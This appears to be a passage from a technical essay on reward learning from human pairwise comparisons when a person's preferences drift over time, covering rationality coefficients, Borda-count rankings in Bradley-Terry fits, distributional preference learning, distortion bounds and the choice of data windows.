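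A theorem supports the claim about rankings when the rest of the model is correct and data are unlimited. With few observations and a prior, a wrong β can change which reward function looks best, and simulations by Ghosal and colleagues show that this can be harmful.

RLHF penalizes a chatbot for moving away from the original model, usually measured by KL divergence, so the size of the rewards affects its behavior as well as their ranking. Only the ranking would matter if the chatbot always picked the top option. If the penalty has weight λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/λ). Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either of two answers and λ = 0.5. With the correct reward gap of 2, the trained chatbot gives the better answer 98% of the time. With an estimated gap of 1.25, it does so 92% of the time, the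 same as if it had been trained on the correct reward with λ raised to 0.8.

Staying closer to the original model isn't always bad, and might be a sensible precaution if preferences really are unstable. Engineers who adjust λ until the outputs look right can also cancel out a uniform compression without knowing about it, but not one that affects brevity and leaves accuracy unchanged.

### What happens when researchers get β wrong

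No experiment described here tests drifting preferences directly, but several show what happens when an analyst treats other structured behaviour as noise.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people moving around small grid worlds whose rewards depended on the colours of the cells. They fitted β using five pieces of feedback for each of four calibration rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. They measured regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. When the simulated people were very unreliable, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default β = 1 and about the same regret as the true β. Overestimating β was far more harmful than underestimating it.

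They explain the asymmetry with a bound. If someone's choice is worse than the best one by d, the likelihood of the true reward is at most e^(−βd), so a high β can nearly rule out the truth after a few mistakes. The same reasoning applies to out-of-date answers, which are mistakes when judged by current preferences. In the running example, each choice of A multiplies the odds of a +2 gap over a −2 gap by 7.4 if β is 1, but only by 2.2 if β is 0.4. A low β therefore delays a wrong conclusion but doesn't prevent it. After 100 comparisons split 69 to 31, the odds for +2 exceed a trillion to one even with β = 0.4.

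Fitting β also helped with some simulated people who weren't noisily rational. Ghosal and colleagues found that it lowered regret for people who were short-sighted and for people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Fitting β often did much worse than using the correct model of the bias. For extremely short-sighted people, the model fitted the behaviour well, but it did so about equally well for all the candidate rewards, so the good fit did little to identify the right one.

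The test with real people had only seven users, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the remaining one. They deliberately made the controls for the demonstrations hard to handle. Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people were nearly always right. Fitting helped most when the system chose which kind of question to ask. Drift could interfere with that choice too, because a system that treats a change of mind as carelessness may stop asking the questions that would reveal the change.

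Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), *Human irrationality*, found worse results for the default model. They generated 20 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards, and simulated people with various biases. A robot observed up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference. If it assumed Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 10 when the person had some other bias, it could end up assigning the true reward a lower probability than it had at the start, so it would have done better to ignore the person. Chan and colleagues did not fit β to each simulated person, and β = 10 treats people as highly reliable, so some of the damage may come from the overconfidence that Ghosal and colleagues describe.

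Correctly modelled biases, however, were often an advantage. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their reward, and the robot learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on their reward. This cut the robot's average log loss, which measures how improbable it considered the true reward, from 1.38 to 0.69. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that even a rough model of drift would be better than none. Giles and Chan's simulations of learning demonstrators also suggest this.

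Bobu and colleagues use a low β as a warning. Their robot arm moves cups from a shelf to a table, and it has three features for what a person might care about: efficiency, closeness to the table, and distance from a laptop. It estimates β together with the weights on these features. The robot inferred the right weights from both a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table and a real, slightly clumsy one, with a high β for the first and a lower β for the second. When a simulated demonstrator kept the cup away from the person's body, which was not one of the three features, the robot's belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

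For physical corrections, the robot similarly compares the force a person used with the smallest force that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about. If the person used much more force than that, the robot estimates a low β, meaning that the person was probably after something else. In one example, a person kept pushing the arm to hold a cup upright, a goal outside the robot's model. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly changed the weight on closeness to the table and began to oscillate, while with an estimated β it mostly left the weight unchanged.

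One could use the same idea to look for drift by fitting β separately to short stretches of data. With the reward scale held fixed, if β is high for each stretch but low for all of them together, the preferences probably changed between stretches. But the drop can have other causes. When Bobu and colleagues combined demonstrations from 12 people who all had the same instructions, β came out slightly lower than for a good single demonstration because some of the demonstrations were clumsy. They also warn that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise when one of its hypotheses happens to fit fairly well, especially if it has many hypotheses.

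### Animals whose goals change

Neuroscientists have compared models with fixed and changing rewards more directly, using animal behaviour. A thirsty mouse in a maze may head for water, drink, and then explore. Under a model with one fixed reward, much of the exploring looks like a poor attempt to reach the water.

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) models the reward as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every location, with weights that vary smoothly over time. According to *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), this method predicted animal behaviour better than any before it. The 2023 paper replaces the smooth changes with sudden switches between a few separate rewards. Its model predicted behaviour better than the existing methods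 on several real data sets, which suggests that the animals' goals changed in steps.

Some behaviour that looks like a change of goal may instead reflect the animal's memory of past events. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke et al., 2025) presents a model in which both the reward and the animal's way of acting on it can depend on what happened before. The model outperforms those without this history, and the paper cites earlier evidence that mice in perceptual tasks take past rewards and decisions into account. So if a time-varying reward predicts behaviour better than a fixed one, the fixed reward is missing some regularity, but that regularity may not be a change in what the animal wants.

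An analyst can also make the opposite error and record noise as preference change. If the reward can change freely at every step, the analyst can explain each choice as exactly what the animal wanted at that moment, with no mistakes. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that time-varying rewards make IRL more ambiguous, because many rewards can fit the behaviour at every step. Other methods limit the ambiguity by assuming, for instance, that rewards follow a random walk or that the number of different rewards is known. The paper's method looks for the explanation with the fewest changes in reward.

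### What could tell drift from noise

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation, any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces that behaviour. If the observer acts on the person's behalf without knowing the reward, the loss under at least one possible reward is at least half the largest loss possible.

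Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not settle the matter, because absurd explanations are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. For example, the person may want exactly what they do at each moment, or want nothing and act by rote. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar length with the opposite reward, in which the person always does the reverse of what they want. This part of the argument is semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one.

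Their setting can cover behaviour that depends on the date, so the result applies to the running example even when the analyst has a date for every choice. The person may have come to prefer B, or they may still prefer A but have started picking the option they like less 88% of the time. The usual model excludes the second explanation by requiring β to be at least zero, which most people would accept but which doesn't come from the data.

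Under that assumption, one way to tell preference change from noise is to ask the same question twice on the same day. If the gap had been 0.80 all along, the two answers would agree 57% of the time, whether a minute or six months separated them. In the running example, two answers from the same day agree 79% of the time, while answers from two dates drawn at random from the whole period agree only 57% of the time. However, people may remember and repeat their earlier answer, which would also raise same-day agreement. The questions that Keswani and colleagues repeated within each session would allow this check.

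Even without deliberate repeats, drift can show up in the order of the answers. If mistakes were independent, the correlation between neighbouring answers about the same pair would be zero. In the running example it is about 0.51, because the choices of B are concentrated in the last quarter. Such a correlation does not prove drift, since fatigue, mood and habit can also make mistakes cluster. And if a person's preference changes independently before every comparison, the answers are uncorrelated, and the fluctuation cannot be distinguished from noise using the choices alone.

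Response times might separate β from the reward even in undated data. Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates randomly around a trend v, the difference in reward, until it reaches a threshold, +b for option A or −b for option B. The "drift" in the model's name is this trend, not preference drift. The probability of picking A is σ(2bv), so 2b plays the role of β. People with a higher threshold take longer and make fewer mistakes. Choices depend only on the product of b and v, but response times depend on them in a different way.

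If the threshold b is 0.5, the average response time is tanh(v/2) / (2v), which is 0.19 for a gap of +2 or −2 and 0.24 for a gap of 0.80. Someone with a steady, mild preference would take about 25% longer on average than the person in the running example, even though both pick A 69% of the time. But a steady person with a threshold about 10% lower would match both the choices and the average time, so the analyst also needs to know the threshold to tell the two people apart.

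Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to estimate it from the distribution of response times, relying mostly on the fastest answers. They then weight each choice by a function of its response time and prove that the average converges to the population's average preference, even if every answer comes from a different anonymous person. They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, their estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average of the individual preferences (1 means an identical direction). The ordinary estimate levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, so the gain on real data was small.

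*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses response times to help a model adapt to people unlike those in its training data. On simulated data, using response times raised a GPT-2 model's accuracy for unfamiliar people from 69% to 88%, though accuracy for familiar types fell slightly. On food choices by 42 real participants, accuracy for unfamiliar people rose from 63% to 71% when the model saw 16 earlier answers from each person.

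Neither paper models change over time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* gives each type of person a fixed reward. Echenique and colleagues study differences between people and assume a common threshold, though they acknowledge that caution may vary over time. Their mathematics would also apply to one person whose preferences differ between dates, if the threshold stayed the same. In the running example, it would recover the average gap of +1.0 instead of the compressed 0.80. That would still rank A first, and finding today's gap of −2 would still require knowing which answers were recent.

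## Which ranking survives averaging over time

With only two options, as in the running example, a fixed estimate puts first whichever option the person chose more often. But with three or more, the option that the person liked best for most of the period can come second, because a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options in the same way as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

### The date as hidden context

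Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the effects of hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but is unavailable to the reward model. Hidden context can be the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator was applying, or the date. They give the example of annotators whose preferences depend on the day of the week or the month while the reward model ignores both.

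They write the utility of option a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, drawn at random for each comparison. If z is the date, u(a, z) is r_t(a), so their results cover drifting preferences as long as the dates come from a fixed distribution, as they do in a fixed collection period. They mention time only in that one example, so the translations into dates below go beyond their paper.

### A fit that counts wins

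In an election, a candidate's Borda count is the number of rivals ranked below them, added up over all ballots. For pairwise comparisons, an option's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over the other options. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry fit with unlimited data ranks options by Borda count, whatever the hidden context is. They assume that all pairs are equally common in the data and that the reward function can give every option any number.

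The proof takes three steps from the matching condition, under which predicted wins equal actual wins.

1. When all pairs are equally common, the condition for option i is Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ p̄(i,j), with both sums over the other options j. The right side is i's Borda count multiplied by the number of other options.
2. Add ½ to both sides. Since σ(0) = ½, the left side becomes F(r(i)), where F(x) = Σ σ(x − r(j)) and the sum now includes every option. F is the same function for all options.
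3. F is strictly increasing because σ is. So r(i) is greater than r(k) exactly when i has the higher Borda count.

Engineers often add a penalty on large rewards. The penalty adds a positive multiple of r(i) to the left side, which therefore still increases with r(i), so the theorem still holds. But the last step requires σ to be strictly increasing. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces σ with a curve that can have flat stretches, so two options with different fitted rewards can have the same Borda count.

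### Each period counts by its share of the data

The probability p̄(i,j) is an average over dates, so the Borda count is one too. If each period supplies a share w_t of the comparisons, and all pairs are equally common within each period, then

Borda(i) = Σ w_t · Borda_t(i),

where Borda_t(i) is the option's average win rate during period t. In effect, each period is a bloc of voters whose size is its share of the data.

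Suppose a person ranks A over B over C 60% of the time and B over C over A the other 40%, and always picks the option they prefer at that moment.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B comes first, although A was the person's favourite most of the time. B's fitted reward is 0.31 higher than A's, so the model predicts that B beats A in 58% of comparisons, but A beats B in 60% of their comparisons in the data. If the analyst refits the model without C, A comes first, with a reward 0.41 higher than B's.

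C affects the order of A and B because A loses to both B and C in the second period, while B never loses to C. For A to come first overall, the ranking that puts it first has to hold for more than two thirds of the data, not just half. If there were eight options like C, each below B in both periods and above A in the second, A would need more than 90%.

Each period is weighted by its share of the comparisons, not by its length. If the company had collected labels twice as fast in the first period, that period would have supplied 75% of the data and A would have ranked first. Changing the labelling budget can therefore reverse the ranking even if the person's preferences change on the same dates.

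### When the assumptions fail

Pairs are rarely equally common. Shirali and colleagues show that if the company draws both options independently from a distribution that makes some options more common, the ranking follows a weighted Borda count, in which each rival counts in proportion to how often it appears. They tested how much these weights matter on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, after estimating how much the respondents valued each answer. Changing how often the answers appeared changed the ranking in 306 of the questions and changed which answer came first in 136. Half the time, shifting less than 23% of the probability from some answers to others was enough.

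In some datasets, certain pairs are unusually common. The function F then differs from option to option and the proof fails, as *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out. In the three-option example, A moves to first place if the person compares A with B more than twice as often as each other pair, even though the win rates in the table stay the same. If the company also compares different pairs at different dates, as in the earlier spring and summer example, the formula for combining periods no longer applies.

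The other assumption fails when the reward function is too simple. For example, a reward that is a multiple of an answer's length can put only the longest or the shortest answer first. If a person always picks the medium-length one, it has a Borda count of 1 but still can't come first. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that reward functions that are linear in several features can break basic principles of voting theory, such as Pareto optimality, which requires A to rank above B if everyone prefers A. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm for linear rewards that reduces such violations.

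A neural network is much more flexible, but it has to generalise from a small number of comparisons to new prompts and answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that sparse data and a parametric reward function both obscure the underlying voting rule in practice. The theorem is therefore a good guide to what a flexible reward model tends towards, but it does not exactly describe any trained model.

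### How strength of preference enters

The person in the three-option example never made a mistake, so the strength of their preferences didn't matter. It matters under the Bradley-Terry model, where people make fewer mistakes when the gap in reward between two options is larger. In the next table, the person's reward gap between A and B has one value 60% of the time and a different one the remaining 40%.

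| Gap, 60% of the time | Gap, 40% of the time | Fitted gap, error-free choices | Fitted gap, logistic choices | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −10 | +0.41 | −0.78 | −3.94 |
| +0.1 | −3 | +0.41 | −0.69 | −1.14 |
| +3 | −3 | +0.41 | +0.37 | +0.60 |
| +3 | −10 | +0.41 | +0.29 | −2.20 |

In the first row, A ranks first if choices are error-free, and B ranks first if they are logistic. While the person prefers A, the gap is only 0.1, so they pick A just 52% of the time. While they prefer B, the gap is −10, and they almost never pick A. Overall, A wins 31.5% of the comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.78.

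Very strong preferences add little, however, because σ flattens out at large gaps. Moving from −3 to −10 lowers the average gap by 2.8 but the fitted gap by less than 0.1. In the last row the fit still puts A first, although B is far better on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students badly. The same thing can happen to one student over a year. Suppose the reward for other content minus the reward for grant information is +1 for eleven months and −50 in the month when the student applies for aid. The average gap is −3.25, but the fitted gap is +0.71, so the chatbot would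 leave the grant out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an exact formula for error-free choices, in which an option's Borda count replaces strength of preference. The Borda count is the option's percentile among all the options in each hidden context, averaged over the contexts. An option that is slightly better than everything else in March gets the same credit for March as one that is vastly better.

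### When the order matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found a condition under which the fit does rank options by average utility. Suppose each option's utility varies around its own average, and these deviations are independent between options and all have the same distribution. Then, given a mild further condition that excludes certain odd distributions, ranking by Borda count gives the same order as ranking by average utility. This works because when A has a higher average than B, A's utility is distributed like B's but shifted upwards, so A does at least as well as B against every third option and wins more than half of its comparisons with B.

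Day-to-day moods that affect every option equally and independently would meet this condition, but most of the drift considered so far would not. With two options, the condition implies that the gap varies symmetrically around its average. In the running example the average gap is +1, and the actual gap is 1 above it for three quarters of the period and 3 below it for the rest, so the condition fails. The fit happens to rank the options the same way as the average there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

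Borda count can rank an option too low when its utility varies more than that of other options. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 always has utility a, and an option from 0.8 upwards has utility 2a or 0, depending on a coin toss. Every option's average utility is a, so the option at 1 has the highest average. But it wins only 55% of its comparisons, while an option at 0.79 wins 89%. Standard preference learning produced utilities that closely followed the Borda count, not the average.

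Borda count can also favour a variable option. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2026) gives an example in which robot control programs are ranked by how much of a task they complete. One program scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 otherwise, another scores 1 in 30% of trials and 0 otherwise, and a third always scores 0.8 or 0.9. Their averages are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.85. The first program nevertheless beats each of the others about 70% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks it above the more reliable third program. More trials only reduce the uncertainty around this wrong order. *AnyRank* recommends comparing average scores directly when scores are available, but most human preferences have no such score.

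Both examples arise because Borda count depends on how often an option wins. It therefore penalises an option that is excellent half the time and useless otherwise, and favours one that is excellent 70% of the time. If each trial is a day, a restaurant that someone loves on seven days out of ten and can't stand on the other three would outrank one they always like.

The Borda count can rank options differently from their averages even when the majority agrees with the averages on every pair. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, A is worth 10 for 60% of the time and 0 otherwise, B is worth 3 for 90% of the time and 1 otherwise, and C is always worth 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair the option with the higher average wins most comparisons. But B has the highest Borda count, 0.65 compared with 0.60 for A.

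### No method can recover the average from comparisons alone

A different fitting method would not solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two possible people who always give A a utility of 0. The first values B at 3 half the time and −1 the other half, while the second values B at 1 half the time and −3 the other half. B is better on average for the first person and worse for the second. Yet both pick B exactly half the time, so any method would give them the same ranking and be wrong about one of them. The earlier argument from Shirali and colleagues, which added indifferent people, covers choices with random errors.

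Dates would not help distinguish these two people. If the halves are spring and summer, both always pick B in spring and A in summer, so their dated records are also identical. Dates help only if people make mistakes, because the error rate within a period indicates the size of the gap. Someone whose choices follow a logistic model would pick B in 95% of spring comparisons if the gap were 3 and in 73% if it were 1.

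Pairwise comparisons also hide which rankings a person held. Suppose one person alternates between A over B over C and its reverse, while another alternates between B over A over C and its reverse. Both people's answers split evenly on every pair. Asking for their favourite of the three options would tell them apart, because the first person never names B and the second never names A. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for three-way comparisons for this reason in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, where preferences differ between hidden types of annotator instead of between dates.

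In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) define persistent disagreement τ as the variance across annotators of their average answers, where answers are scored +1 or −1. They prove that τ can be determined from pairs of answers by the same annotator to a repeated question, but not from anonymous binary answers. The rate at which two different annotators disagree is exactly τ/2 higher than the rate at which one annotator disagrees with themselves.

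The same algebra works with dates in place of annotators. In the running example τ is 0.435, twice the difference between the earlier agreement rates of 79% (same day) and 57% (random dates). Without repeats, any τ from 0 to 0.855 would fit the 69% share for A. At 0 the person has a steady, mild preference for A, and at 0.855 they never make a mistake but often change their mind. Saravanan and colleagues add that people with no preference may answer at random because the form requires a choice. Letting them abstain would show how often this happens.

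### Learning a distribution instead of a number

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each option a range of utilities instead of a single one. In one version the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each option. The probability that A beats B is then

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. The other version gives probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values. The spread represents hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it doesn't vanish as the data grow. In the simulation with options from 0 to 1, DPL correctly found a large spread for the options above 0.8.

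For a whole dataset, they calculate r², the variance of the options' mean utilities divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within options. A low r² means that hidden context accounts for much of the variation. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some labels reflect which answer is more helpful and others reflect which is less harmful.

| Training labels | r², mean and spread | r², ten values |
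|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without access to the criterion behind each label. In the original data, harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels, so a model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To make this harder, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human annotators, it agreed with them only 63% of the time. The drop in r² shows that DPL can detect a strong, deliberately created conflict, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would detect gradual drift. The original data also suggest that a date is only partly hidden if the prompts contain clues to it, such as mentions of current events.

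A low r² also doesn't identify the hidden context. In the running example, DPL with equal spreads for A and B would give an r² of about 0.11, the same as for a person with a steady, mild preference for A. DPL also treats the utilities of the two options as independent, although a change of date can affect both at once.

DPL can make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution and tested the scores on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The ordinary model trained on the combined labels ranked the harmful answer higher in 25% of the pairs, compared with 13% for the cautious score with ten values. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Applied to drift, such a score would favour options that the person never strongly disliked. That may be sensible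 if old preferences could return, but the score doesn't measure what the person wants now.

### How bad the ranking can get

The examples so far show that Borda count can choose an option with a lower average utility than the best one, but not how much lower. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A method with a distortion of 5 might achieve only a fifth of the best possible average utility. They assume that users have different preferences, with utilities between 0 and 1, and make Bradley-Terry choices with rationality coefficient β. The results also apply to one person if each "user" is that person on a random date.

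Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The bound is 1.08 for β = 1, 1.31 for β = 2 and 5.0 for β = 10. It gets worse as people choose more reliably (higher β), because error-free choices contain no information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. For Borda count, the distortion is at least about β when β is large, and it grows no faster than β².

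Nash learning from human feedback does better in the worst case. It selects a mixture of options that no other mixture beats more than half the time, and for large β its distortion is about β/2, which is the best possible. In the three-option example it would choose A, which beats each of the other two options 60% of the time, and it would still choose A if C were removed.

The gap between RLHF and Nash learning widens when the trained chatbot has to stay close to the original model, as it does in RLHF. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β, and it is unbounded if the company samples the two answers in a pair in a correlated way. Nash learning keeps its bound of about β/2. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't claim that typical preference data come close to them.

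Distortion also measures success by average utility over all users, or here over all dates, rather than by current utility. In the three-option example, if B over C over A is the more recent ranking, Nash learning picks the option the person now likes least. Borda count picks the one they now like best, but only by luck. If the two rankings had come in the opposite order, Nash learning would have picked the person's current favourite and Borda count their second choice.

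### Is Borda count a fair way to combine past and present selves?

There is a reasonable case for ranking by Borda count. If the person preferred A to B throughout, A gets the higher Borda count, so the ranking can go against today's preference only where that preference changed at some point. The rule also doesn't require comparing how strongly someone felt in March with how strongly they felt in June. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Catering to the preferences a person held in their most extreme week could be dangerous too.

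Borda count also tends to find compromises. In the three-option example, B is always the person's first or second choice, while A is their last choice 40% of the time. If the two moods keep alternating and the system can't tell which one the person is in, B is a sensible option to offer.

But a compromise can be something the person never much wanted. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader. One gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have an average of 1, but medium ones win 50.3% of their comparisons and rank first. A single reader who had each of these three sets of preferences equally often would get medium summaries every time.

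*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) shows more generally that a perfect fit to a person's pairwise choices can lead to very bad decisions if that person has mixed preferences. It constructs a case, with a conflict that is not about dates, in which every explanation of a certain simple form that fits the choices perfectly leads to a decision rule with a regret of almost ½. The worst possible rule in that case has a regret only slightly above ½.

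Borda count is also easy to manipulate. In the three-option example, suppose the person wants A to win and falsely reports during the first period that C is better than B. A then comes first with a Borda count of 0.6, ahead of C with 0.5 and B with 0.4. The person has a reason to lie only if they foresee the change in their preferences, but some people do. Alice, the user who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food, was similarly trying to bind her future self.

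The main objection is to how the average weights preferences. In an election, each voter has one vote because each has a stake in the result. The average instead weights a past preference by the number of labels the company happened to collect while the person held it. This may be acceptable for moods that come and go, if the company collects labels evenly. But after a lasting change of mind, the person has to live with the result while holding the new preference, and there is no obvious reason why the old one should count for more just because they held it longer.

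Shirali and colleagues argue that how to combine preferences is a social and political question as well as a technical one. For groups, they suggest fitting a separate reward for each type of user and averaging the rewards. If the comparisons are dated, an analyst could similarly fit a reward for each period and average them using openly chosen weights. In the running example, B ranks first whenever the earlier period's weight is below one half.

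## How much old data to keep

If the comparisons are dated, the analyst can choose how much weight to give each period. An analyst who wants to estimate today's preference has good reason to favour recent answers, but discarding older ones makes the estimate noisier. The right balance depends on how the preference changes and how quickly new answers come in.

### Lag, bias and variance

An estimate's lag is the weighted average age of the answers behind it. Its bias is the difference between today's gap and the value the estimate would approach with unlimited data of the same kind. Its variance measures how much it scatters around that value because the number of answers is finite.

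Pooling all the data gives every answer the same weight, so the lag is half the length of the record. A sliding window keeps only the last w days, which cuts the lag to w/2. Exponential discounting keeps all the data but multiplies an answer's weight by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each day of its age. The fitted gap still approaches the log-odds of an average choice probability, now computed with the discounted weights.

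Suppose the running example covers 12 months, with the switch after nine. The options then compare as follows.

| Data used | Lag in months | Weight on the new preference | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 months | 6 | 25% | +0.80 |
| Last 6 months | 3 | 50% | 0 |
| Last 4 months | 2 | 75% | −0.80 |
| Last 3 months | 1.5 | 100% | −2.00 |
| All, weight halves every 3 months | 3.5 | 53% | −0.10 |
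| All, weight halves every month | 1.4 | 88% | −1.30 |

The three-month window has no bias because it contains only answers from after the switch. Discounting with a half-life of one month has nearly the same lag, but it always gives some weight to answers from before the switch, so it understates how much the person now prefers B. With 10,000 comparisons over the year, using the three-month window raises the standard error from 0.02 to about 0.06, a small increase compared with the bias of 2.80 that it removes.

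The analyst doesn't know when the switch happened, but they can know how long each method takes to recover from one. After a complete reversal like this, a window of w days ranks the options correctly once w/2 days have passed, and discounting a long record does so after one half-life. The pooled fit takes as long as the old preference lasted, which is nine months here.

### The best window for a steady trend

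Suppose instead that the gap moves by v per day, always in the same direction. The person answers m comparisons a day, and each gives information I = p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking A. I is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and about 0.10 at a gap of 2.

As long as the gap changes little within the window, the fitted gap is close to the average gap over the last w days, which is the gap of w/2 days ago. The bias is therefore vw/2. The window holds mw comparisons, so the variance is 1/(Imw). The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

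v²w²/4 + 1/(Imw).

A longer window raises the first term and lowers the second. The derivative with respect to w is v²w/2 − 1/(Imw²), and setting it to zero gives the best window:

w = (2/(Imv²))^(1/3).

At that length the variance is exactly twice the squared bias. For v = 0.01, m = 20 and I = 0.25, the formula gives the cube root of 4,000, or about 16 days.

| Window | Bias | Sampling error | Typical (root-mean-square) error |
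|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 7 days | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 16 days | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 30 days | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 90 days | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 365 days | 1.83 | 0.02 | 1.83 |

Pooling a whole year of answers almost eliminates sampling error, but the 20 answers from a single day give an estimate four times as accurate. The figure for the year is for a gap that crossed zero halfway through. If the gap only reached zero today, the flattening of σ would reduce the bias to about 1.50, which is still far larger than the error from one day of data.

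The analyst has to guess v, but a rough guess is enough. Someone who guesses twice the true drift rate will choose a window of 10 days, and someone who guesses half the true rate will choose 25. In both cases the typical error is about 0.15 instead of 0.14.

Extra labels reduce the error less than they would with a fixed preference. At the best window, the typical error is proportional to (v/(Im))^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons per day, compared with four times for a fixed preference. More are needed because the best window gets shorter as the number of daily comparisons grows. With 160 comparisons a day, it falls from 16 days to 8.

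An analyst who is sure that the trend is steady can do better still by fitting a straight line to the gap over the whole year and reading off today's value. The typical error is then about 0.06. But this relies on the change being a trend rather than a random walk.

### Discounting as a soft window

Similar formulas describe exponential discounting. If today's answers have weight 1, yesterday's have weight γ, and so on back through a long record, then

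mean lag = γ/(1 − γ) days,

effective length = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) days.

The effective length is the square of the sum of the daily weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Multiplying it by m gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would produce the same variance. For γ = 0.95, the mean lag is 19 days and the effective length is 39 days.

If we count age in whole days in the same way, a 39-day window also has a mean lag of 19 days. For every γ, a window with the same mean lag as the discount also has the same variance, so neither is better under a steady trend. The 16-day window corresponds to γ = 15/17, or about 0.88. Some software treats weights as counts. With γ = 0.95 the weights add up to only 20 days of answers, so such software would report a standard error about 40% too large.

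### A random walk needs a different rule

If the gap follows a random walk, old answers go out of date more slowly. Let q be the variance of each day's step. The gap w days ago differs from today's by a random amount with variance qw, and the average gap over the window differs from today's by an amount with variance qw/3. The expected squared error is

qw/3 + 1/(Imw),

which is smallest at w = √(3/(Imq)), where the two terms are equal.

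With 20 comparisons a day, I = 0.25 and daily steps with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best window is 15 days and the typical error is 0.16. This window is almost the same as for the trend, but choosing the wrong one adds much less error. Pooling a year of data gives a typical error of 0.55, compared with 1.83 for the trend, because a random walk often reverses direction. However, halving the best achievable error now takes 16 times as many comparisons a day.

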